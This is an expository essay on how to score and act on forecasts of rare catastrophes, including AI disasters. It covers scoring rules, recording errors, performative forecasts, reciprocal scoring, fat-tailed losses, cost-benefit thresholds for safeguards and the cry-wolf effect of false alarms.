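When outcomes share a cause, scoring can also reward gambling. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give an example in which a hidden coin toss decides whether every later coin in a series has a two-thirds or one-third chance of landing heads. An honest forecaster, who doesn't know the hidden result, reports 50% for every flip and has an expected logarithmic penalty of 0.69 per flip. A gambler guesses the hidden result and reports the matching probability, two-thirds or one-third, for every flip. The gambler's expected penalty is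 0.64 per flip if the guess is right and 0.87 if it is wrong. Over a long series, a gambler who guessed correctly will almost always beat the honest forecaster. In a tournament about AI, the speed of AI progress could similarly affect many outcomes, so a prize for first place alone would tempt people to forecast as if they knew that speed.

Adding common events to the tournament gives evaluators more data, but mostly about skills other than forecasting rare events. In another of Paleka and colleagues' examples, half the questions have even odds and half concern events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts all the rare events perfectly, but knows nothing about the others, gets an average Brier score of 0.125. A forecaster who gives every rare event a 5% chance, but is moderately good at the even-odds questions, wins with a score of about 0.10, because lower Brier scores are better.

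### When the records are wrong

Outcomes can also be recorded incorrectly. Let η be the chance that a "yes" becomes a "no" in the records, or the reverse. If the true probability is p, the probability of a recorded "yes" is

η + (1 − 2η) × p

Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability that evaluators will record the event as having happened, because evaluators can grade forecasts only against their records. If those records are wrong 1% of the time, whether or not the event happens, the best report for an event with a 0.1% chance is 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 1.1%. For an event with a 1% chance, it is about 2%. The best reports therefore differ by less than a factor of two, although the risks differ by a factor of ten. A forecaster who reports 1.1% for the rarer event may be seeking the best score rather than trying to be cautious.

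Errors of this size are realistic. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% for questions that an AI system resolved by searching the web, and they note that the betting site Polymarket has repeatedly settled questions wrongly or controversially. They also show that, if true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, a forecaster facing a 1% error rate can improve their logarithmic score by keeping forecasts between about 2% and 98%. Errors would matter even more in a tournament made up entirely of rare events.

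Evaluators can correct most of the damage with little work. Among 1,000 questions about 0.1% events, a 1% error rate would produce about 11 recorded disasters, of which 10 would be mistakes. Someone could check all 11 by hand in a few days. Real harms missing from the records are harder to find. Investigators would not overlook the death of a tenth of humanity, but they might blame a storm for a power failure that an AI system caused. If they missed one AI-caused failure in five and made no other errors, a forecaster who put the risk at 1% would get the best expected score by reporting 0.8%.

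### Grading only the disasters

People rarely evaluate forecasts when nothing happened. If forecasters are judged only after disasters, anyone who always predicts a disaster will look brilliant. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) illustrate this problem with two cases in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. After the 2008 financial crisis, newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted it. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, though the Supreme Court later acquitted the scientists.

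If an evaluator scores yes-or-no forecasts only in cases where the harm occurred, a forecaster can get a perfect score by always reporting 100%, because false alarms are never penalized. Multiplying the penalty for a miss also gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate the risk, but a weaker one, because false alarms still lower their scores.

Lerch and colleagues demonstrate the effect with 10,000 simulated outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and a larger unpredictable part. The "perfect" forecaster knows the predictable part. The "unconditional" forecaster knows only the long-run distribution, so it gives the same forecast every time. The "extremist" also knows the predictable part but adds 2.5 to every forecast, which is 2.5 standard deviations of the outcomes. The table gives their scores under the CRPS, which grades whole distributions (lower is better).

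| Forecaster | All outcomes | Only the highest 5% of outcomes | All outcomes, with weight only on high thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but scores best when the evaluator looks only at extreme outcomes. This happens when outcomes are hard to predict, as AI catastrophes clearly are. When the predictable part of the outcome is large enough, the perfect forecaster scores best even on the extreme cases.

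Evaluators can safely select cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. For example, they could collect every AI release that a forecaster gave more than a 5% chance of causing harm and count how many did. This sample includes false alarms, so evaluators can detect exaggerated forecasts.

### Scores that concentrate on extremes

The last column of the table comes from a threshold-weighted score, which emphasizes extreme outcomes without rewarding forecasters who exaggerate how likely those outcomes are. Like the version of the CRPS that emphasizes early AGI dates, it gives some thresholds more weight than others, or counts only those in the range that matters.

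Suppose an evaluator cares about AI-caused damage above $100 billion. The forecaster's distribution gives a probability that damage will exceed each threshold above that amount, and the evaluator adds up the Brier scores for those probabilities. If the damage turns out to be only $20 billion, it exceeds none of the thresholds, so a forecaster who predicted a $500 billion disaster is penalized at every threshold from $100 billion to $500 billion. The evaluator never drops a case because of its outcome, so honest reports still get the best expected score.

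The choice of method has changed conclusions about AI weather models. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models with HRES, a leading physics-based model, on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. The table shows the results for heat.

| Model | Share of heat records missed | Share of predicted heat records that did not occur |
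|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 47% | 65% |
| GraphCast (AI) | 70% | 50% |
| Aurora (AI) | 73% | 29% |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 82% | 50% |

When Biegert and colleagues scored the models only on records that occurred, HRES generally scored best, because scoring this way ignores its many false alarms. Under a threshold-weighted squared error, HRES did considerably worse than all three AI models on forecasts made several days ahead. Earlier studies had reached conflicting conclusions about whether AI could predict extreme weather, partly because they used different scores.

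The threshold-weighted squared error isn't neutral either, because it penalizes a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss when the forecast and the outcome are equally far from the threshold on opposite sides. Forecasters still do best on average by reporting their mean, but someone who fears missed disasters might reasonably prefer a different score for ranking imperfect models. Biegert and colleagues also found that all four models contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes and differed mainly in calibration. A user could therefore remove much of the difference by adjusting the forecasts, for instance based on how often a record occurs when HRES predicts one.

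Giving extreme outcomes more weight in a score doesn't increase the number available for testing forecasts. In simulations by Lerch and colleagues where only about five outcomes were expected to fall in the extreme range, statistical tests that used weighted scores were generally no better at identifying the correct forecast than tests that used the ordinary logarithmic score. According to *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference* (2026), even a score that counts only outcomes above a fixed threshold may fail to distinguish forecasts with different tail indices, which describe how quickly the probability falls as losses grow. Two forecasters could agree on the chance of a $100 billion disaster, disagree widely about the chance of a $10 trillion one, and get nearly the same score.

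### Training models to forecast extremes

Engineers can use the same scores to train forecasting models. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, tried this with wind speeds at 124 British weather stations. They defined an extreme as a speed above 12.5 metres per second, roughly the top 2.5% of observations. After ordinary training with the CRPS, their simplest model was well calibrated overall but underestimated the speed of the strongest winds. The table shows how two additions to the training objective changed its forecasts.

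| Addition to the training objective | Calibration for extremes | Overall calibration | Ordinary CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for poor calibration on extremes | 65% better | 187% worse | 4.8% worse |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS | 45% better | 14% worse | 0.1% worse |

The model's overall calibration error rose by 187%, but from a small starting value, and the improvement on extremes was larger in absolute terms. Unlike the heavily weighted training that made image classifiers worse, the threshold-weighted score improved performance on extremes while only slightly worsening overall calibration.

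Wessel and colleagues trained the same neural network 100 times, changing only the random elements of the training. The 100 versions had almost the same overall score and calibration, but some were fairly reliable about extreme winds and others were badly wrong. Evaluators who looked only at overall performance couldn't have told them apart. Human forecasters with similar overall records could also differ in how well they predict extreme events, because those records consist mostly of ordinary events. Even with 21 months of training data from 124 stations, Wessel and colleagues had too few observations to study much stronger winds, and anyone training a model to forecast AI catastrophes would have no observations of such catastrophes at all.

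### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A successful warning can look like a bad forecast because acting on it changes the risk. Suppose an official delays an AI model whenever its reported risk is 1% or more, and the delay reduces the risk from 5% to 0.1%. If the forecaster reports 1% or more, the official delays the model and the real risk becomes 0.1%. If the forecaster reports less than 1%, the official allows the release and the real risk is 5%, so no report can be correct.

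Researchers call forecasts that affect their own outcomes performative. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) prove that forecasters can keep such forecasts accurate by giving a separate probability for each possible response. A forecast of "5% if released, 0.1% if delayed" stays correct whatever the official does. This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the official's decision, and if no hidden factor influences both. It would fail if, for example, the published warning also inspired someone to misuse the model.

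Correct conditional forecasts exist, but ordinary scoring rules may not reward them. The official can take only one action, so the evaluator can never check the forecast for the other. Suppose the true risk of disaster is 0.5% if the company releases the model and 0.1% if it delays. A delay costs 1 unit, a disaster costs 100, and the official chooses the action with the lower expected cost.

| Reported risk if released | Official's action | Forecaster's expected Brier penalty | Real expected cost |
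|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (honest) | Release | 0.0050 | 0.5 |
| 2% (exaggerated) | Delay | 0.0010 | 1.1 |

A proper scoring rule can encourage false alarms once officials start acting on the forecasts, even if the forecaster doesn't care about AI risk. If an exaggerated forecast of 2% leads officials to order a delay, the forecaster gets a better score because it is easier to predict that nothing will happen after a delay. Nobody will find out that the 2% was wrong. In other situations, forecasters could get a better score by understating the risk.

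Boeken and colleagues prove a general version of this problem. If decision-makers might react to forecasts in any way, no ordinary scoring rule guarantees that honest conditional forecasts get the best expected score, except rules that give everyone the same score. They also identify two ways to avoid the problem.

One approach is to reward the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the decision-maker. In the example, the forecaster would lose 1 unit after a delay and 100 after a disaster. The expected loss is then 0.5 units for honest reporting and 1.1 for exaggeration, so the forecaster no longer gains by exaggerating. However, any report that leads to the right action earns the same reward, so a forecaster could say 0.01% instead of 0.5% without losing anything. Boeken and colleagues fix this by adding a bonus from an ordinary proper score for the action taken, small enough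 that it can't outweigh the difference between a good decision and a bad one. The evaluator has to know the decision-maker's costs and at least roughly how large that difference is, and nobody could collect the penalty after the worst catastrophes.

The other approach compares the forecast with how often the harm occurs in repeated cases, and subtracts an estimate of the unavoidable randomness. Forecasters then gain nothing by steering officials towards situations that are easy to predict. The method needs at least two outcomes for each action that officials take, which is realistic for minor incidents at hundreds of companies but not for a single global catastrophe. It still can't check what would have happened if officials had acted differently. Officials could test other actions by sometimes choosing at random, but it would be wrong to release a dangerous AI model just to score forecasts.

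### Asking forecasters to predict each other

When an outcome won't be known in time, evaluators can score forecasts against something they can observe sooner. In reciprocal scoring, organizers randomly divide people with strong forecasting records into two teams and reward each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. This lets them score a forecast for 2100 the next day.

Reciprocal scoring relies on forecasters expecting each other to look for the truth. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, illustrate this with three people who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all answer zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful research. Each of these is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing their answer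 alone. But if two of them know that the third will always do the research, and all three expect careful research to lead to the same number, only 500 million can win.

Real forecasters may not meet these conditions. Someone who knows an important fact that the other team is likely to miss has a reason to leave it out of their forecast. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information, because if each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. Bias is a more serious problem. If a forecaster believes that a risk is 0.3% but expects the other team to multiply its odds by ten out of caution, the forecaster can expect the best score by reporting about 3%. Karger and colleagues answer that people with excellent records are unlikely to be biased, but this is less reassuring for AI catastrophes because nobody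 has a record of forecasting them.

In 2021, Karger and colleagues reported two tests of reciprocal scoring. In the first, they used questions with answers they could check, and randomly assigned forecasters to reciprocal scoring, an ordinary proper score, or a control group with no reward for accuracy. The two scored groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the control group. In the second test, teams of highly accurate forecasters estimated how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from Covid-19. The teams converged on a ranking that the researchers considered sound in hindsight, though nobody could observe what would have happened under the policies the government didn't adopt.

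The first test is good evidence that reciprocal scoring motivates people about as well as real outcomes do, at least on questions of that kind, but it can't show that forecasters are accurate about 2100. In their 2022 proposal for existential-risk tournaments, Karger and colleagues warn that agreement between teams "is no guarantee of truth", because the teams may share a misconception.

In 2022, superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of a gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad, which it achieved three years later. If one of them had said 50% while the other team's median was 2.3%, reciprocal scoring would have penalized that person heavily, even though their forecast turned out to be much closer than their colleagues'. Organizers who use reciprocal scores to choose a panel could therefore remove the people who would have corrected its forecast.

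### Early-warning questions and conditional trees

Evaluators can also ask about events that should happen sooner if a catastrophe is on the way. Karger and colleagues suggest assembling clusters of such questions, each strongly related to the long-run risk but only weakly related to the others, so that together they cover different routes to disaster. They also suggest "shadowing" each long-run question with a reciprocal one, which gives forecasters some feedback while they wait.

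The best questions are about events that are reasonably likely to happen and would be informative if they did. Karger and colleagues use nuclear war as an example. A nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the risk of human extinction, but it is so unlikely that asking about it would almost never teach anyone anything. Minor naval clashes in the South China Sea are far more likely but would barely change the risk.

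A conditional tree makes the supposed connections between events explicit. Karger and colleagues give an example with illustrative numbers, in which the questions are, in order, whether AI will score above 70% on a programming test by 2030, whether the world economy will grow by more than 15% a year by 2045, and whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070.

| Programming score above 70% by 2030? | Growth above 15% a year by 2045? | Probability of this branch | Probability of catastrophe by 2070 |
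|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 22.5% | 20% |
| Yes | No | 27.5% | 8% |
| No | Yes | 5% | 5% |
| No | No | 45% | 1% |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives a total probability of 7.4%. This rises to 13.4% if the answer to the programming question is yes and falls to 1.4% if it is no. Learning whether the Red Sox will win the World Series would leave it at 7.4%.

Karger and colleagues grade a question by its Evidence Ratio. They take the average probability of catastrophe that forecasters give if the answer is yes, subtract the average they give if it is no, and ignore the sign. They then divide by the average of the forecasts' standard deviations in the two cases, plus a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. If the average probabilities are 13.4% and 1.4%, and the standard deviations are 6 and 2 percentage points, the ratio is about 12 / 4, or 3.

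The ratio measures how much forecasters expect the answer to matter, but not whether they are right. Evaluators can score the programming forecast in 2030, but the score won't show whether the 20% and 8% were sensible. A panel could agree that programming ability is an important warning sign, forecast it perfectly, and still be mistaken about what it means for human survival. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of long-run risk, so choosing the best short-run forecasters would not have settled who was right about extinction.

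Karger and colleagues proposed testing the trees by showing policymakers forecasts from trees with high and low ratios and seeing which forecasts changed their minds. That would measure persuasiveness, and a persuasive tree might still be wrong. They described their own estimates of how much these methods could reduce risk as guesswork. Trees are still useful for finding out why people disagree. If two forecasters both expect rapid growth but give catastrophe probabilities of 20% and 0.2%, they can look for the source of their disagreement somewhere other than growth.

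### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't act on estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI. They distinguish three sources of probabilities. Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from many similar accidents in the past. Scientists can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact partly from well-tested physical theory. Forecasters of human extinction from AI have neither similar past events nor a reliable theory, so they rely on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that good results on ordinary questions don't show that this judgement is reliable for rare or unprecedented events, and they note that estimates vary very widely.

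The sample-size calculation supports their point about measurement. If it takes over a thousand independent outcomes to distinguish a 1% probability from 0.1%, nobody can build a track record of forecasting extinction accurately. Reciprocal scores and conditional trees don't solve this problem, because both eventually depend on other forecasters' beliefs.

Forecasts of smaller AI disasters are much easier to score. In the LEAP survey, the experts' median probability of such a disaster by the end of 2050 was 62%, and the public's was 35%. If the experts' figure were right, about 50 independent questions with a gap of that size would separate the two groups' scores by two standard errors. Governments could collect enough evidence within a few years by asking forecasters about many kinds of less serious incident.

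In his dispute with Nassim Taleb, Tetlock argued that protecting institutions against every extreme event would be extremely expensive, so governments have to set priorities, and that requires probabilities. An official who spends nothing on AI risk because the estimate is unreliable has in effect treated the probability as too low to matter, with no better evidence than the estimate had. But Tetlock's argument shows only that officials need some judgement of likelihood, not that they should treat a panel's 0.3% as different from 0.1% or 1%.

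Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay favours policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they repeat that estimates of catastrophic AI risk lack a sound basis, and develop this approach in more detail. They want governments to collect better evidence about how people use AI and what goes wrong, and to prioritise resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Much of this would be worthwhile whether the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% or 10%. Stronger cyberdefences, for example, also help against ordinary criminals. The disagreement about probabilities is harder to avoid when a precaution is expensive and worthwhile only if the risk is high.

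## When does a small probability justify costly precaution?

A precaution is worth taking if the expected harm it prevents exceeds its cost. A 0.1% risk can therefore justify spending billions if the harm would be enormous and the precaution works well. A measure that doesn't reduce the risk isn't justified, even if it is cheap and the risk is 20%. The basic action threshold ignores how well a precaution works because it assumes that acting removes the danger.

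### Paying to reduce a risk

Suppose an AI company thinks there is a 5% chance that its new model will cause $10 billion in damage. A safeguard would cost $200 million and cut the risk by a fifth, to 4%. Let p₀ be the risk without the safeguard, p₁ the risk with it, L the loss and C the cost of the safeguard. The company should buy it if

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

The left-hand side is 0.01 × $10 billion, or $100 million, so the company would be paying $200 million to prevent an average of $100 million in damage. Someone who used the basic threshold would reach the opposite decision, because the safeguard costs 2% of the loss and the risk is 5%. If a measure removes a fraction f of the risk, the correct threshold is

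p₀ > C / (f × L)

With f = 1/5, the threshold is 10%, five times as high as for a safeguard that removes the whole risk.

Reducing a smaller risk can be a better use of money. Suppose a company's product has one flaw with a 5% chance of causing $10 billion in damage and another with a 0.5% chance of causing the same damage. If a $10 million fix would cut the smaller risk to 0.1%, it would prevent an average of $40 million in damage, so the company should pay for it. The value of a safeguard also depends on which ones are already in place. One that cuts the 5% risk to 4% prevents an average of $100 million in damage, but a second that removes a fifth of the remaining risk prevents only $80 million.

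Companies rarely know f, but they can use its average. A safeguard with even odds of cutting the risk by two percentage points or doing nothing is also worth $100 million. *Policy Implications of Statistical Estimates* (2020) applies similar reasoning to UN peacekeepers. In that paper, whether sending them lowers the expected loss depends on how large a reduction in conflict policymakers need, how likely the peacekeepers are to achieve it, and how their cost compares with the cost of continued conflict. A government might accept a 10-point reduction if peacekeepers were cheap but require 20 points if they were expensive.

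### Why the probability of crossing a line isn't enough

The example assumes that every disaster costs $10 billion. Real disasters vary in size, but forecasters usually estimate only the probability that the harm will exceed some threshold, such as $100 billion in damage. Taleb (2019) argues in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* that such probabilities are a poor guide to risk. He describes a trader who predicts that the market will rise but bets on a fall. If the market has a 70% chance of rising by 1% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%, it will probably rise, but the average change is a loss of 2.3%, so betting on a fall is profitable on average.

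The problem is worst for fat-tailed harms, whose probability falls slowly as their size increases. In a Pareto distribution, a standard model of fat tails, the share of disasters above K that also exceed some larger amount x is (K/x)^α. A smaller exponent α means a fatter tail. To find the average size of disasters above K, start with K and add up these shares for every larger amount:

average = K + K / (α − 1) = K × α / (α − 1)

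If losses follow a power law with tail exponent α, the average loss among disasters that exceed a threshold K is 2K when α = 2 and 11K when α = 1.1. It is infinite when α is 1 or less. For thin-tailed distributions such as the normal, the average gets closer to K as K increases, so assuming that every disaster causes a loss of exactly K introduces little error when K is large.

The table applies this to a 5% chance of damage above $100 billion, assuming a safeguard cuts the risk of disasters of every size by a fifth.

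| Size of disasters above $100 billion | Average damage | Share above $1 trillion | Damage the safeguard prevents on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always just $100 billion | $100 billion | 0% | $1 billion |
| Pareto, α = 2 | $200 billion | 1% | $2 billion |
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | $1.1 trillion | 8% | $11 billion |

A safeguard that costs $5 billion is worth buying only in the last case, even though the forecast probability is 5% in all three. Expected harm can even rise when the probability falls. If a policy cut the chance of a disaster from 5% to 2.5% but changed α from 2 to 1.1, the expected damage would rise from $10 billion to $27.5 billion. This might happen if a rule prevented many moderate failures by moving everyone onto a single AI system, whose rare failures would be much worse.

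How well the probability of passing a harm threshold indicates expected harm depends on where the threshold is set. The LEAP panel's 62% chance of at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage gives little idea of the expected harm, because it covers everything from a train crash to the end of civilization. The panel's catastrophe question has much less of this problem, because a disaster that kills more than 10% of humanity can kill at most ten times that many people. That limit doesn't apply if we also count the future generations that extinction would prevent.

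### Taleb's case for precaution

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) use fat tails to argue for early action even when evidence is scarce. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* responds to the epidemiologist John Ioannidis, who had warned early in the Covid-19 pandemic that governments were making decisions without reliable data. They reply that evidence of a rare disaster always arrives after the disaster, and that greater uncertainty can make the case for precaution clearer, just as a passenger who is unsure of the pilot's skills should get off the plane while it is still on the ground.

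More data may not help much. For a Pareto distribution with an α of about 1.13, it takes around 10¹⁴ observations to estimate the average as reliably as 30 observations do for a normal distribution. Taleb and his co-authors put α below 1 for deaths in pandemics, which would make the average infinite if the number of possible victims were unlimited. They therefore recommend studying the shape of the tail instead of forecasting an average. The Netherlands, for example, builds its dykes for extreme sea levels.

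This argument applies to harms that multiply. If the number of computers infected by a self-spreading cyberattack grows at a continuous rate of 20% a week, it rises 55-fold in 20 weeks. If the rate is instead equally likely to be 10% or 30%, its average is still 20%, but the average increase is 205-fold, because the faster rate raises the average increase by far more than the slower rate lowers it. Uncertainty about the growth rate therefore raises the expected harm, even if the best estimate of the rate stays the same.

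For systemic threats to survival that can multiply, Taleb and colleagues demand "evidence of no harm" before anyone takes the risk, and they support precautions without waiting for evidence of harm. They don't extend this demand to ordinary dangers, and they accept that some claims about risk are frivolous. An AI system that copies itself across the internet or helps someone design a contagious virus seems to pose this kind of systemic threat. A hiring tool that rejects good applicants doesn't, because one company's mistake doesn't make another company's more likely.

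They also dismissed forecasting tournaments as a way to assess extreme risks, calling "superforecasting" a masquerade. Tournaments grade forecasts of whether something will happen, but insurers and governments need to know how bad it could be.

### Tetlock's reply

*False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) answers that superforecasting was not designed to measure extreme risks. It came out of tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored to improve analysts' judgements. The tournaments used questions that would resolve soon and whose answers experts considered between 10% and 90% likely. Better forecasts of small naval clashes could still give early warning of a larger war.

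Like Jeffrey, they separate forecasts from decisions and let policymakers choose how strong the signs of a threat must be before raising an alarm. A lower threshold catches more real threats but causes more false alarms. The table gives their figures, which are hypothetical but roughly based on the accuracy of tournament participants.

| Real threats that trigger an alarm | False threats that trigger one, superforecasters | False threats that trigger one, ordinary forecasters |
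|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

Suppose governments assess 10,000 possible threats, of which 100 are real. With superforecasters, catching 50 of the real threats causes 1,584 false alarms, and catching 99 causes 8,910. Each of the 49 additional catches brings about 150 more false alarms, so the more cautious policy is better only if a miss is more than 150 times as bad as a false alarm. People who worry about human extinction would easily accept that ratio. But the advantage of skilled forecasters shrinks from 15 percentage points to 6 as the policy becomes more cautious, and it would disappear if governments responded to every possible threat.

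Few governments could afford to do that, which leads to Tetlock and colleagues' main objection. If nobody can distinguish more likely threats from less likely ones, anyone with a frightening enough story can veto a technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. Supporters of precaution must therefore decide how improbable a story has to be before they ignore it. They make that decision using tacit probabilities, which nobody can check or improve because they aren't written down.

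Tetlock and colleagues concede that they expect their methods to help less and less as events become rarer, and that they don't know where the benefit ends. They agree that forecasts of a war that might kill millions need to give whole probability distributions and be scored differently.

*The Probability Conflation*, a rejoinder by Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), adds that small errors in a probability can become huge errors in the size of a disaster. Suppose a government wants to prepare for the amount of damage that has a 1% chance of being exceeded. If its estimated probabilities are ten times too low throughout the tail, it will underestimate that damage by a factor of about 3 when the tail exponent α is 2, 8 when α is 1.1 and 100 when α is 0.5.

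They also ask whether more accurate probabilities ever help anyone. For example, they ask whether a military commander would do anything differently if analysts raised their estimate of the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%. Tetlock and colleagues had used an example with a much larger change, in which intelligence briefings in late 2019 raise a US president's probability of a pandemic from 1% to 10%. Both examples are fair, because far more of the thresholds at which someone would act lie between 1% and 10% than between 15% and 17%.

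Taleb and colleagues show that expected harm can't be calculated from the probability of exceeding a threshold without some estimate of the tail. But their approach still requires judgements of likelihood, since someone has to judge whether a new technology could cause a harm that multiplies. For pandemics and wars, researchers can estimate the tail from centuries of records. No such records exist for AI catastrophes, so any estimate of their tail would be as much a matter of opinion as their probability.

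### How economists set alarms for financial crises

Financial crises are common enough for economists to test alarms on past data. Alessi and Detken (2011), in *Quasi real time early warning indicators for costly asset price boom/bust cycles*, looked for signs that a boom in share and property prices would end in a serious slump. In an earlier version, *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles* (2009), they tested 89 indicators on 18 countries. An indicator signals when it rises above a certain percentile of its own past values, and the signal is correct if a costly boom begins within six quarters.

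Alessi and Detken choose the percentile by minimizing a policymaker's loss:

loss = θ × (share of costly booms missed) + (1 − θ) × (share of quiet periods with a false alarm)

The policymaker chooses θ, which is higher the more they worry about misses. An indicator is useful only if using it leads to a smaller loss than both always raising the alarm and never raising it.

The same test works for AI. Suppose 10 of 1,000 model releases would cause serious harm, and a warning system flags 8 of them along with 99 of the 990 safe ones. Each false alarm causes 1 unit of loss.

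| Cost ratio | Total cost of never delaying | Total cost of always delaying | Total cost of following the warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 990 | 119 |
| 20 | 200 | 990 | 139 |
| 99 | 990 | 990 | 297 |
| 500 | 5,000 | 990 | 1,099 |

The system is worth following at cost ratios from about 12 to 445. Companies would do better to ignore it below that range and to delay every release above it. Alessi and Detken found a similar limit with real data. Their best indicators, which tracked credit and money across many countries, helped only policymakers who didn't fear one kind of error much more than the other.

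"Equal weights" can be misleading here. In the AI example, one missed harmful release is 10% of all possible misses, and 99 false alarms are 10% of all possible false alarms. A policymaker with θ = 0.5 therefore treats one miss as being as bad as 99 false alarms. Even with θ = 0.4, which seems to favour avoiding false alarms, one miss is treated as being as bad as 66 false alarms.

The economist Peter Sarlin proposed a different version in 2013. *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction* explains that his weight μ applies to each individual error instead of to the two error rates. The cost ratio is then μ / (1 − μ), and the action threshold is 1 − μ. Alessi and Detken (2014), in *On policymakers' loss functions and the evaluation of early warning systems*, object that small changes in μ change the results too much. For rare events, for example, raising μ from 0.98 to 0.99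 roughly doubles the cost ratio from 49 to 99 and halves the threshold from 2% to 1%. Policymakers can avoid the confusion in both versions by stating how many false alarms they would accept to prevent one miss.

They should also state it before looking at the results. Sarlin and Gregor von Schweinitz found that thresholds tuned to past crises shift whenever new data arrive, partly because of noise. A government using such a threshold could raise or cancel an alarm even though the danger hadn't changed. An AI company that relaxed its threshold after every quiet year would have the same problem.

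Alessi and Detken suspected that most central bankers had a θ below 0.5, meaning that they were more averse to false alarms than to missed booms. A central banker who misses a boom can cut interest rates after the crash, while one who ends a boom because of a false alarm will face public anger. Even a correct warning may bring criticism, because nobody sees the crash it prevented. AI companies have similar incentives when they consider delaying a model, but they may have no equivalent of a rate cut if the model causes harm.

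### When false alarms make people stop listening

False alarms can also make later warnings less effective. Roulston and Smith (2004) begin *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* with Aesop's fable of the shepherd boy. They estimate that six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 when they run to help, and that a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each. The response would cost a tenth as much as the loss, so the boy should shout whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%. As many as 90% of his alarms could then be false, but the villagers in the fable stop responding after two or three false alarms.

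To model this, Roulston and Smith assume that fewer people respond when the warning threshold is lower. In their simplest version, the share who respond equals the threshold t, so 10% respond to a forecaster who warns at 10%, and 60% respond to one who warns at 60%. The forecast probabilities are accurate and spread evenly from 0% to 100%. If precautions cost almost nothing, the average loss, as a fraction of the loss from one disaster, is

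1/2 − t × (1 − t²) / 2

Without warnings, the average loss would be 1/2. If the warning threshold is t, the part of that loss that follows a warning is (1 − t²) / 2, and people prevent a share t of that part. The average loss is lowest when 3t² = 1, which gives a threshold of about 58%. Without the cry-wolf effect, the best threshold would be close to zero. The UK Met Office was using a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, which looks far too high unless people ignore frequent warnings.

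In a more general version, precautions cost 1% of the loss and people are more patient. In the case where adjusting the warning threshold helps most, the best threshold is about 30%, which cuts the average cost by more than half compared with warning at 1%. When high probabilities are rare and people are very impatient, the reduction is less than 5%. AI catastrophe is closer to this second case, since most forecasters never give it a probability near 30%. A regulator who waited for a 30% forecast would probably never issue a warning.

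*Socio-meteorology* (2021) reports a similar effect in a simulated town that gradually loses trust in flood warnings. Even when false alarms cost nothing and forecasts are accurate, the town suffers least if forecasters warn only when the probability of a flood is fairly high. But both results come from models, and Roulston and Smith acknowledge that researchers understand little about how false alarms affect real behaviour.

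The cry-wolf effect is a reason to issue fewer warnings, not to report lower probabilities. Roulston and Smith say forecasters who publish probabilities should never adjust them for how people will respond. The effect matters less when compliance is mandatory. If a regulator can order a company to delay a model, the company can't ignore the order just because the last one proved unnecessary, though the regulator might lose political support after too many unnecessary orders.

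### Average losses and very bad ones

People who can't absorb the losses from a disaster may reasonably accept more false alarms than someone who only wants to minimize the average cost. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, illustrates this with a hazard that occurs about once a month and causes a loss of 1 unit, where protection costs 0.1 units a day. The average loss is lowest when forecasters raise false alarms on 8% of safe days, but losses in an unusually bad month are lowest when they raise them on 23%.

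At 8%, the warnings catch 47% of the hazards and the average monthly loss is 0.81 units. At 23%, they catch 75%, but the average loss rises to 0.99, almost the same as with no warnings. Accepting the extra false alarms therefore adds about 0.18 units to the average monthly loss but makes a ruinous month less likely.

Warnings about extremely rare events may not reduce the average loss. They reduce it only if the number of warnings per event is below the share of events forecasters catch, divided by the ratio of the cost of protection to the loss. If forecasters catch only 1% of disasters and protection costs a tenth of the loss, they must issue fewer than one warning for every ten disasters. If protection costs a thousandth of the loss, they can issue just under ten warnings per disaster. Being bad at predicting AI catastrophes is therefore a reason to issue fewer warnings when precautions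 are expensive, but it matters much less when precautions cost little relative to the harm.

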